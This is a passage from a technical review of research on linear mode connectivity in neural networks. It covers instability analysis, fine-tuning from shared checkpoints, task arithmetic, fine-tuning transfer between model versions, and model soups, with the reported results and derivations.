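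They also changed the hidden layer. When each neuron took input from only a small patch of the image and had its own weights, the two runs stayed connected. A convolutional layer, which also works on small patches but reuses the same weights at every position, gave a larger barrier, and so did an attention layer. This suggests that sharing weights across positions raises the barrier, although the test covers only very small models.

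Harder tasks made connectivity worse. To compare datasets, Altıntaş and colleagues divided the barrier by the networks' accuracy, which gives the share of accuracy lost at the worst point on the line. This share grew from MNIST to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Frankle and colleagues' results fit the same trend, since their ImageNet networks needed a much larger fraction of training to become stable than their CIFAR-10 networks did.

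### A change to a single weight

SGD noise acts at every step, so instability analysis cannot separate its effect from the sensitivity of training itself. Summers and Dinneen isolated this sensitivity by comparing two ResNet-14 training runs that were identical except for one randomly chosen first-layer weight. They changed its starting value by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three epochs, one network had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%, though both finished near 90%. Trained networks that had started with one such difference disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% for networks with entirely different starting weights. A single hidden layer was enough to produce this sensitivity, but a model without hidden layers did not show it.

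Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether changes this small also create a barrier. They trained a network to some step t, copied it, added a small perturbation to one copy, and trained both copies with the same data order and augmentation. The perturbation was either the gradient from one random batch, which imitates an extra training step, or random noise added to all the weights. They measured its size relative to the size of the weights at initialisation.

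For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier in training loss, as did a perturbation of a single weight. The same perturbation only 0.5% of the way through training gave much smaller barriers, and after the halfway point only perturbations of 10% gave any barrier at all. Perturbations scaled to match the SGD noise of one step gave barriers no higher than those from continuing SGD noise, as expected if noise at later steps adds to the divergence.

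Kwok and colleagues compared the finished networks in three other ways:

- **Distance between the weights.** It grew during training, but not exponentially, as a simple linear model of chaotic systems predicts. In the image classifiers trained from random weights, the barrier rose steadily with the logarithm of the distance.
- **Barrier after weight matching.** It was no lower than before matching.
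- **Similarity of activations in the last block.** Earlier and larger perturbations made the activations less alike, and pairs with less similar activations had higher barriers.

Weight matching usually helps independently initialised networks at least somewhat. Because it did not help here, Kwok and colleagues conclude that instability makes the copies compute different functions and does not merely swap their neurons. As with other narrow ResNets, a better search might still find a neuron order that helps. Matching also moved slightly more neurons in the pairs with higher barriers, which suggests that some neurons may have exchanged roles.

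Training settings changed how sensitive the networks were, but none removed the sensitivity at the start of training. A wider, shallower ResNet was the most stable, and a warm-up ten times longer also helped, but a barrier remained even with both. The effect of batch size is unclear. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) states that large batches and small learning rates counteract SGD noise, while Altıntaş and colleagues found that batch size made no significant difference in their experiments. Kwok and colleagues' main text reports that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but their appendix reports the reverse for both.

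### The same test on pre-trained networks

Kwok and colleagues also perturbed networks during fine-tuning. When they fully pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, the barrier in training loss was 0.00 for perturbations from 0.001% to 1%. When they swapped the datasets, the barriers were at most 0.01. A checkpoint from the first 0.24% of pre-training behaved much more like a randomly initialised network.

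Tiny changes still grow into large differences in weights during fine-tuning, but the copies stay in one basin as they separate. They end up about equally far apart whatever the size of the change. In the first setting, a perturbation near the start of fine-tuning left the finished networks 39.4 apart when its size was 0.001% and 40.4 apart when it was 1%.

More pre-training did not always lower the barrier. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT language model from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps. On two tasks, deciding whether a sentence answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They saw a similar reversal with OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Among vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a model with additional training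 on ImageNet had barriers about ten times larger than those of the same model without it. In the language models, the distance between two finished networks also predicted the barrier between them poorly or not at all.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pre-training may overfit the original data and make a model brittle. As evidence, they note that the last BERT checkpoint was less accurate on the new tasks before fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because those accuracies were between 44% and 54% on two-choice tasks, which is close to guessing. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint was the most accurate of the three on both tasks, though these results are averages over only two runs.

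### Mountainsides and ridges

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, propose a picture of the loss landscape that would produce these results. In this picture, training is like walking down a mountainside, passing the high ridges before the lower ones. Two copies of a network that separate near the top can end up on opposite sides of a high ridge, but if they separate after passing it on the same side, only lower ridges can come between them.

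To test this picture, they copied a ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 of 160 and measured the training error on the line between the copies throughout the rest of training. Copies from epoch 0 had a wide region of high error between them from early on. Copies from epochs 1 and 2 descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 epochs a lower ridge of error appeared between them and lasted until the end. Copies from epoch 15 had only a small bump between them. The earlier the copies were made, the wider the final angle between them.

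Singh and colleagues also derive an estimate of the barrier's height. Let Δ = B − A be the difference between the two finished networks, and let H_A and H_B be their Hessians, the matrices that describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum the loss has no slope, so near A the loss on the line is about

L(A) + ½a² ΔᵀH_AΔ

and near B it is about

L(B) + ½(1 − a)² ΔᵀH_BΔ

Multiplying the first by 1 − a and the second by a, adding them, and subtracting the ramp between the two end losses gives

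barrier at a ≈ ½a(1 − a) Δᵀ[aH_A + (1 − a)H_B]Δ

If the two Hessians are similar, the estimated rise in loss is largest at the midpoint, where it equals ⅛ΔᵀHΔ. The barrier therefore depends on how far apart the networks are and how sharply the loss curves along the line between them. Connected copies can be far apart, so this estimate implies that the line between them runs mostly along directions where the loss hardly curves.

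The estimate came reasonably close to the measured barriers for ResNet-20, but its derivation assumes that A and B are near each other, and they are not. Singh and colleagues give a toy example, the function (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and rises to a height of 1 between them. Its second derivative at both minima is 8, so the estimate is ⅛ × 8 × 2² = 4, four times the actual barrier.

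The picture fits the results well but does not explain where the ridges come from or how to detect them during training. Yunis and colleagues found that simple measures of convexity show no obvious change at the point when the outcome is settled. The abstract of the 2026 ICML invited talk *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* still lists a mathematical definition of the ridges as future work.

### Barriers made of curvature

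A flat loss along a path does not guarantee that SGD can move along it. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) argue in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that noise pushes training away from narrow parts of a low-loss valley, even if the valley floor is level.

Their toy model is a particle with a position y along a valley and x across it. The loss is ½g(y)x², so the whole floor at x = 0 has zero loss, and g(y) sets how steep the walls are at y. Random noise of strength T knocks the particle sideways, so x² averages T/g(y). The loss pushes the particle along the valley with a force −½g′(y)x², which averages −½T g′(y)/g(y). (Di Carlo and colleagues' formula for the force is twice as large, apparently because they dropped the factor of ½, but the direction is the same.) The particle therefore drifts towards flatter parts, and in the long run the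 time it spends at y is proportional to 1/√g(y). If the walls are four times steeper in one stretch, the particle spends half as much time there. If the valley had 20 sideways directions and all of them became four times steeper, the factor would be 2²⁰, or about a million. Di Carlo and colleagues call this effect an entropic barrier. In training, T corresponds to the strength of the SGD noise, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

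They looked for the effect in wide ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, using Draxler and colleagues' chain-of-points method to find low-loss paths between them. The loss stayed flat or fell along the paths, while the curvature rose sharply away from the two ends. They then placed networks part of the way along a path and trained them with SGD, returning them to the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the ends, and did so faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as predicted. Near the ends, the networks moved back even though the loss was slightly higher there.

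Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the copying experiment of Frankle and colleagues with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. As the copies shared more epochs of training, the bump in loss on the straight line between them shrank quickly. The bump in curvature persisted through more shared epochs, so some pairs with almost flat loss between them still had a sharper region in the middle. If early training puts the copies in one low-loss basin, curvature may still confine them to separate parts of it.

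The evidence for this last step is indirect, because Di Carlo and colleagues tested the drift only on curved paths between independent networks, not on straight lines between copies. They also acknowledge that the method used to find a path may affect the curvature measured along it. The curvature bump does not directly harm averaging, since the midpoint network still has low loss. But if the same forces act between copies, SGD would be unlikely to stay at the midpoint.

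## Fine-tuning from a shared pre-trained checkpoint

In instability analysis, copies of a network share the early part of training on one task, whereas fine-tuned copies share a complete training run on a large general dataset and then train on a new task. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested how this affects the loss barrier.

### ImageNet weights against random weights

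The experiments used a ResNet-50 without BatchNorm, so the results do not depend on recomputing normalisation statistics after averaging. One group of networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet and the other from random weights. Three of the four tasks came from DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in several styles. These tasks were "real" (photographs), "clipart" and "quickdraw" (sketches by players of a drawing game). The fourth was CheXpert, which involves detecting five heart and lung conditions in chest X-rays. Each task had 50,000 training images. Training lasted 100 epochs on DomainNet, while on CheXpert it lasted 200 for the fine-tuned networks and 400 for the others. The fine-tuned networks were better on all four tasks. On clipart, their test accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 57.9% for the networks trained from random weights.

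Neyshabur and colleagues measured test performance and loss along the line between pairs of trained networks. Fine-tuned pairs had no barrier, and some networks on the line did slightly better than both endpoints. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers.

The fine-tuned pairs started from identical pre-trained weights, while the other pairs started from different random weights. To separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of pre-training, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more pairs from identical random weights. The barriers were slightly smaller but still large. Frankle and colleagues also found large barriers between copies of a network made at step 0, before any training. Removing the barrier therefore required shared weights that had already been trained.

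On CheXpert, test performance peaked and then declined as the networks overfitted, so the team interpolated between the best checkpoints of different runs and also between their final checkpoints, with similar results. Even within a single run, there was a small barrier between the best and final checkpoints when training started from random weights, but none when the network was fine-tuned.

### Features, distances and mistakes

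Neyshabur and colleagues compared what the networks compute using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between images in one layer match those in another. CKA ranges from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match), and reordering neurons does not change it. The table gives the values for CheXpert.

| Pair | First layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
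| Two fine-tuned networks | 0.671 | 0.823 | 0.605 | 0.409 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuned network and its checkpoint | 0.623 | 0.459 | 0.290 | 0.188 | 0.045 |
| Fine-tuned network and one from random weights | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| Two networks from random weights | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.042 |

"Layers" 1 to 4 are the four successive groups of blocks in a ResNet-50. The fine-tuned pair is far more alike in the early groups, but in the last group its similarity is only about four times higher. The near-zero values in the first layer are surprising, since Jordan and colleagues found that some first-layer filters of independently trained ResNet-50s were nearly identical. Their networks were trained on ImageNet, not X-rays, but the value for clipart is just as low (0.003). The difference between the rows is probably more reliable than the exact values.

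The distances between networks were as follows.

| Task | Two fine-tuned networks | Two from random weights | Fine-tuned network and its checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clipart | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Quickdraw | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 | 237 |

The table's caption calls these feature distances, but they are probably distances between weights, as both the main text and the appendix describe them. On DomainNet, the pairs trained from random weights were about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned pairs. On CheXpert, the pairs trained from random weights were only 28% further apart but still had a barrier, another sign that distance alone does not determine connectivity.

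The last column also shows that the fine-tuned networks moved partly in the same direction. If two networks each move a distance r from the checkpoint and end a distance d apart, the cosine of the angle between their movements is 1 − d²/(2r²), which is 0 when the movements are perpendicular. The cosine is 0.31 to 0.38 for the DomainNet tasks and 0.64 for CheXpert.

Neyshabur and colleagues also report that two fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes. The CheXpert results support this. In each of the five conditions, the number of images that only one network in a pair got right was 16% to 32% lower for the fine-tuned pair than for the pair trained from random weights, although all the networks were about equally accurate. The clipart results are less convincing. Only one network was right on 1,203 images for the fine-tuned pair and 1,631 for the pair from random weights, but the pair from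 random weights made many more mistakes overall. When one fine-tuned network was wrong, the other was right about 16% of the time, compared with about 13% for the networks from random weights, so by that measure the fine-tuned networks' mistakes overlapped slightly less.

### A formal definition of a basin

Researchers often use "basin" loosely for any region of low loss. Since curved low-loss paths connect most trained networks, that usage could put nearly all of them in one basin. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore defined a basin as a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Such a set is an (ε, δ)-basin if it meets three conditions:

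1. The loss is nearly level inside the set. At a random point, it differs from the set's average loss by at most ε on average.
2. The loss is higher just outside. Start at one random point, go through a second one to the edge of the set, and add random noise with a total length of about δ. The loss there must exceed the set's average by at least 2ε on average.
3. The loss also rises straight ahead. Follow the same line to the edge and continue past it by a random distance on the scale of δ. The loss must again exceed the average by at least 2ε on average.

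They fitted the definition to the fine-tuned pairs, using the test error rate as the loss.

| Task | ε | δ | Average error in the basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.0038 | 49.14 | 21.1% |
| Clipart | 0.0054 | 98.28 | 21.5% |
| Quickdraw | 0.0034 | 49.14 | 32.9% |

On real photographs, the error stays within about 0.4 percentage points of 21.1% on average. Moving a distance of about 49 outside the basin, a quarter of the distance between the two networks, raises the error by at least 0.76 points on average. Pairs trained from random weights did not fit into one basin for any reasonable ε.

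Neyshabur and colleagues extended the line beyond both networks, from a = −1 to a = 2, to find the edges of the basin. The two fine-tuned networks lie close to the edge, which is consistent with the slightly better results between them. The fitted values describe the basin only along this line, although the definition covers sets of any dimension. The first condition also uses an average, so a set containing a narrow spike in the loss could satisfy it and still have a barrier.

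All the DomainNet tasks have the same 345 classes, so a network fine-tuned on one style of image can also classify images in another. Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between networks fine-tuned on three different styles, for example between one fine-tuned on clipart and one on photographs. Performance improved in the middle of the line, and they concluded that the networks for all three styles share one basin.

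### How much pre-training is enough

Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from checkpoints saved during ImageNet pre-training. Accuracy on quickdraw stopped improving after about epoch 10 of pre-training, whereas accuracy on real and clipart kept improving until about epoch 60. The gain in training speed levelled off at about epoch 10 for all three tasks.

ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which checkpoint to fine-tune from. It jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate dropped, but checkpoints from epochs 29, 30 and 31 worked about equally well, as did those from epochs 59, 60 and 61. The gains for fine-tuning came earlier, while ImageNet accuracy was on a plateau. To explain this, Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that pre-training enters its final basin at some point and that any later checkpoint is good enough for fine-tuning. They infer this from accuracy and training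 speed, not from barriers between networks fine-tuned from the early checkpoints.

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) pre-trained a RoBERTa language model from scratch and fine-tuned two copies from each of several checkpoints. They fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and measured accuracy along the line between the two copies' weights. The accuracy drop disappeared for checkpoints with more than 6,250 steps of pre-training. They estimate that this took about 5% of the computation used to pre-train BERT.

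### Fine-tuning choices in language models

In their main experiments, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of networks from T5, a language model pre-trained by Google, on MNLI and on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task. The networks in each pair differed in one training choice, and the researchers tested 24 networks on the line between them. Pairs were well connected when the two networks saw the data in different orders. They were also generally well connected when each network started with different random noise added to the pre-trained weights, and after 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 training steps. Connectivity got worse if one network trained for longer while the other's training time stayed fixed.

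Qin and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen network. Adapters have 2.38% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. When two runs used the same starting weights but different data orders, performance dropped negligibly near the midpoint of the straight line between the trained networks. Adapters that started from different random weights had a large drop, although a trained curved path did connect them. Qin and colleagues suggest that having more trainable weights improves connectivity. The starting weights offer a simpler explanation, because adapters with different random starts are in effect small, independently initialised networks.

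Networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can be connected even when they are trained on different examples. Qin and colleagues split the MNLI training data into two halves, trained one network on each, and found the pair well connected. They also paired networks trained on different datasets for the same task, such as MNLI and the similar but harder ANLI, or film reviews and business reviews. Along the line between the two networks, accuracy on the first dataset fell steadily while accuracy on the second rose, and no network on the line was clearly worse than both ends. Moving from MNLI to ANLI, the networks first began to misclassify the MNLI examples that had been hard to learn, and they classified the easy ANLI examples correctly before the hard ones.

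Qin and colleagues fine-tuned networks on two different tasks, MNLI and SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive). Each network did little better than guessing on the other's task. With more pre-training, the stretches of the line between the two networks with high accuracy on each task moved closer and overlapped more. With 60,000 steps of pre-training, no network on the line was poor at both tasks.

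### Averaging networks fine-tuned for different tasks

The loss barrier is awkward to apply to different tasks, because neither network has low loss on the other's. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared activations instead. If f_ℓ(θ) denotes the activations at layer ℓ of a network with weights θ, they found that

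f_ℓ((1 − a)A + aB) ≈ (1 − a)f_ℓ(A) + a f_ℓ(B)

for networks A and B fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks. They call this cross-task linearity. It is stricter than layerwise linear feature connectivity, because it allows no scaling factor.

In experiments, interpolating the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint gave a network whose activations had nearly the same direction and length as the average of the two networks' activations. This held for a fully connected network pre-trained on MNIST and fine-tuned on rotated digits, a ResNet-18 pre-trained and fine-tuned on separate sets of five CIFAR-100 classes, and published vision transformers and T5 models.

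This helps explain task arithmetic, a method of editing a network by adding fine-tuning updates to it. An update τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained weights θ. Adding two updates, each scaled by λ, gives a network that can do both tasks if λ is well chosen. The reason becomes clearer if we rewrite the sum:

θ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂) = ½(θ + 2λτ₁) + ½(θ + 2λτ₂)

The edited network is the midpoint between two networks, each with one of the updates applied at double strength. If cross-task linearity holds between those two networks, the edited network's activations are the average of theirs.

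Zhou and colleagues took two vision transformers fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on different tasks, averaged their activations at the ninth block, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the pre-trained network. The averaged activations did well on both tasks, whereas one network's activations alone worked only for that network's task.

Subtracting an update makes a network lose the corresponding skill. Since θ is the midpoint between θ + λτ and θ − λτ, cross-task linearity gives f(θ − λτ) ≈ 2f(θ) − f(θ + λτ). Subtracting the update therefore removes about as much from the activations as adding it would contribute. When Zhou and colleagues made this change directly to the activations of a larger vision transformer, accuracy fell sharply on the update's task and stayed nearly constant on the pre-training task.

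More pre-training strengthened cross-task linearity, and so did greater similarity between the pre-training task and the fine-tuning tasks. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks had much less effect. Zhou and colleagues left large language models to future work.

### When the checkpoint itself changes

Developers often train a released model further and publish an updated version. Networks fine-tuned from the old and new versions only partly share a starting point. In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) simulated this by continuing RoBERTa's pre-training on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news articles in turn, with 12,500 steps on each. They then fine-tuned the original and updated versions on ChemProt, a biomedical classification task, and tested 25 networks on the line between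 each pair of fine-tuned networks.

Accuracy dropped only slightly near the midpoint. The drop hardly depended on whether the extra pre-training had lasted 2,500 or 12,500 steps, but it was larger for the version that had just finished the product reviews than for the one that had continued through all four collections, so the kind of text mattered more than the amount. Qin and colleagues also pre-trained a second RoBERTa from scratch. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell steeply between this network and the original, as it did between the independently pre-trained VGG networks that Sharma and colleagues tried to merge.

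Fine-tuning updates made for the original version of the pre-trained model also partly worked on the updated version. Their benefit shrank quickly during the first steps of extra pre-training and then levelled off, leaving accuracy well above that of the updated version without fine-tuning.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on larger models in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They took the update that turned Meta's Llama 3.0 base model into its instruction-following version and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model, both with 8 billion weights. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the 80.5% of Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3.1. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 29.9%, against 50.3% for Meta's version.

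To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-weight model, on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. They then added each update to the other checkpoints. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from steps 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 of the first stage of pre-training, which used general web text. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from steps 6,000 and 12,000 of a second stage, which used more scientific and mathematical text. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

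| Update added | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From checkpoint 1 | | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From checkpoint 2 | 19.0 | | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From checkpoint 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From checkpoint 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | | 77.1 |
| From checkpoint 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | |
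| Its own | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transfer helped within each stage and usually hurt performance across stages. Checkpoint 5 did better with checkpoint 4's update than with its own, but lost about 46 points with checkpoint 1's. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two checkpoints are close together in a linearly connected region.

They infer this from which transfers worked and do not report the loss on the line between any two checkpoints. The edited network is not on that line either. If M and N are two checkpoints and M′ is M after fine-tuning, transfer produces N + M′ − M, the fourth corner of a parallelogram. Another possible explanation is that an update made for a weaker checkpoint is the wrong change for a stronger one, whether or not a barrier lies between them. The second stage raised accuracy from 24.4% to 64.5% in its first 6,000 steps, so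 a checkpoint from that stage had much less left to learn from fine-tuning.

### Long fine-tuning and continued pre-training

In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, on 99,000 mathematics examples and saved checkpoints ranging from 50 to 20,000 training steps. They then interpolated linearly between the weights of the starting model and each checkpoint. GSM8K accuracy changed smoothly along every line, without a pronounced barrier.

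The same team also interpolated between Qwen2.5 base models and their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, which were pre-trained further for programming on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Performance collapsed between the two at all three sizes tested (1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights). With 7 billion weights, the base model solved 63.4% of the problems in a programming test and the Coder model 68.8%, but the interpolated network at a = 0.4 solved only 18.2%. The average score on four general tests fell from 68.8% and 65.1% for the two original models to 43.8% at the same point. In Qin and colleagues' smaller experiment on RoBERTa, performance between the two models dropped only slightly after 12,500 steps of continued pre-training. A descendant can apparently leave its ancestor's basin if it trains for long enough, though the two experiments also differ in model, data and optimiser settings.

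Each of these lines joins a model to another model trained from it. This does not show that two networks fine-tuned separately from the same checkpoint are linearly connected to each other, because linear connectivity is not transitive.

Baumann and colleagues also used points on such lines to reduce forgetting. They trained GPT-2 further on ten kinds of text, one at a time, for 512 batches each. After each kind, they moved the weights only 60% of the way from their old values to the new ones and continued training from there. This improved the model's average prediction across all ten kinds by 0.463 bits per token, compared with 0.386 when they kept the whole change and 0.412 when they instead cut the learning rate to 60% of its original value.

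## Model soups

Developers usually fine-tune a checkpoint many times with different settings, keep the network that does best on held-out examples, and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the weights of several of these networks instead. The averaged network needs no further training and takes no more compute to run than any one of them. This builds on Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint have no loss barrier between them. Wortsman and colleagues extended it by averaging many networks trained with different learning rates, training lengths and augmentation.

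### Three recipes

The uniform soup is the plain average of all the fine-tuned networks. A single badly trained network can spoil it, so Wortsman and colleagues mainly used a greedy soup, which tests each network before admitting it:

1. Measure every network's accuracy on held-out examples and sort the networks from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best network.
3. Average the next network on the list with those already in the soup, and measure the accuracy of the result on the held-out examples.
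4. Keep the new network if the accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list.

Here is a run with four networks and invented accuracies:

| Candidate | Accuracy alone | Average tested | Accuracy of the average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | A | 80.0% | keep |
| B | 79.6% | A, B | 80.7% | keep |
| C | 79.1% | A, B, C | 80.5% | leave out |
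| D | 77.8% | A, B, D | 80.9% | keep |

The soup is (A + B + D)/3. D is the weakest network alone but still improves the average, while the better network C does not. The algorithm never returns to C, so it may miss a better combination. However, with 72 networks it needs at most 143 accuracy measurements, while testing every possible subset would take about 5 × 10^21. The greedy soup can never do worse than the best single network on the held-out examples, but it may do worse on new test data.

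The learned soup averages the networks using a separate coefficient for each one, with the coefficients positive and summing to 1. Gradient descent on held-out examples learns these coefficients, along with a single factor that rescales the logits, by minimising the loss. A variant learns separate coefficients for each layer. Both versions have to hold all the networks in memory at once, which makes them hard to use with large models.

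### Results on images

In the main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that OpenAI pre-trained to match pictures with captions. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings, including learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and between 4 and 16 epochs. They held back about 2% of the training images to choose which networks to include in the soup. They also tested the networks on five other image collections that differ from ImageNet, including one of sketches. The "distribution shift" column gives the average accuracy on these five.

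| Method | ImageNet | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Logit ensemble with greedily chosen members | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Learned soup, separate shares per layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Logit ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Second-best single network | 79.89 | 43.87 |

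The greedy soup kept only 5 of the 72 networks. It beat the best single network by 0.65 points on ImageNet and by 2.9 points under distribution shift. It came within 0.16 points of the full logit ensemble while needing a small fraction of the compute to run. The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best single network on ImageNet, but it was the best method under distribution shift. The two best single networks differ by half a point on ImageNet and by four points under distribution shift, so choosing a network by its ImageNet accuracy does not reliably select a robust one.

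The same recipe worked on larger models. For ALIGN, a similar model from Google, the greedy soup gained 0.5 points over the best of 12 networks. For ViT-G, which Google pre-trained on its internal JFT-3B image collection, the greedy soup kept 14 of 58 networks and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, beating the previous record of 90.88%. The best single ViT-G network reached 90.78%, but Wortsman and colleagues identified it from the test results. The network with the best accuracy on held-out images reached 90.72% on the test set, so the fairer estimate of the gain is 0.22 points. Under distribution shift, accuracy rose from 84.38% to 85.02%.

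Averaging can work even when the sweep doesn't include the best settings. Wortsman and colleagues took a range of learning rates, optimisers or augmentation strengths and averaged only the two networks at its ends. This average usually beat the best single network in the range. Soups also helped when each network's weights had already been averaged over the course of training.

### Why an average can beat its parts

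The absence of a barrier means only that the average of two networks is about as good as they are. The average can be better when their errors, meaning their displacements from the minimum, point in different directions. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², a round bowl with its minimum at (0, 0). The solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of 1, and their errors are at right angles. Their midpoint (½, ½) has a loss of ¼ + ¼ = ½, half that of either solution.

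If two errors have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the loss at the midpoint is (1 + c)/2 times the loss of either solution, so averaging gives no improvement when the errors are identical and cancels them completely when they are opposite. With k solutions whose errors are all at right angles, the average has 1/k of the loss. In a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others, the same result holds if e₁ᵀHe₂ = 0 for every pair of errors e₁ and e₂, where H is the Hessian.

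The solutions also need to be about equally good. If their losses are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and their errors are at right angles, the midpoint has a loss of (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/4. This beats the better solution only if the worse one has less than three times its loss. A uniform soup that includes poor networks can therefore do worse than the best network in it, even when the loss is exactly quadratic.

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, use the same model to show where the gains stop. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share. If 0.2 of a network's excess loss comes from a shared error and 0.8 from errors that are independent between runs, the average of two networks has an excess loss of 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. With five networks it is 0.36, and it can never fall below 0.2. Their full formula divides the independent part into two:

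excess loss = B + V_intra/(N·K_eff) + V_inter/N

N is the number of training runs and B is the loss from the shared error. V_intra comes from fluctuations within a run, and V_inter from lasting differences between runs. K_eff is the number of checkpoints averaged from each run, reduced to allow for their similarity. Averaging more checkpoints from one run lowers only the V_intra term, while adding runs lowers both the V_intra and V_inter terms.

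Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between two fine-tuned networks' movements away from the pre-trained checkpoint, rather than the angle at the minimum of the bowl, because the position of the minimum is unknown. Pairs with wider angles gained more accuracy from averaging, and varying the learning rate, augmentation and random seed produced wider angles.

The angle at the checkpoint can be very different from the angle between the networks' errors. If the checkpoint is at (0, 0) and the fine-tuned networks are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the angle at the checkpoint is 90 degrees. If the minimum of the bowl is at (½, ½), the errors are opposite and the average has no excess loss. If the minimum is at (3, 3), both networks have a loss of 13 and the average has a loss of 12.5, which is only 4% lower. The second case resembles networks that have barely moved towards the solution. It fits the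 results at low learning rates, where soups and ensembles were about equally accurate but both were less accurate than at moderate rates. The angle at the checkpoint shows how differently two networks trained, which helps predict the gain from averaging but does not determine it.

Huang and colleagues found a similar relationship in language models. They compared the main directions of movement in five training runs that started from one checkpoint. Across the ten pairs of runs, the cosine between the directions had a correlation of −0.80 with the gain from averaging, so pairs whose directions were closer to perpendicular tended to gain more.

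### When a soup matches an ensemble

Logit ensembles usually beat their members, so a soup that behaves like an ensemble should beat them too. For two networks A and B, Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference in loss between the soup (1 − a)A + aB and the ensemble with the same proportions:

L_soup − L_ens ≈ ½a(1 − a) × { −d²L_soup/da² + β² E[Var(Δf_Y)] }

The first term in the braces is the curvature of the loss along the line from A to B, and it favours the soup if the loss is bowl-shaped there. The second term measures how much the two networks disagree. Δf is the difference between their logits, and the variance is over classes Y drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities. E averages over the inputs, and β rescales the logits so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy. The second term always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the networks have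 similar logits or the soup is confident.

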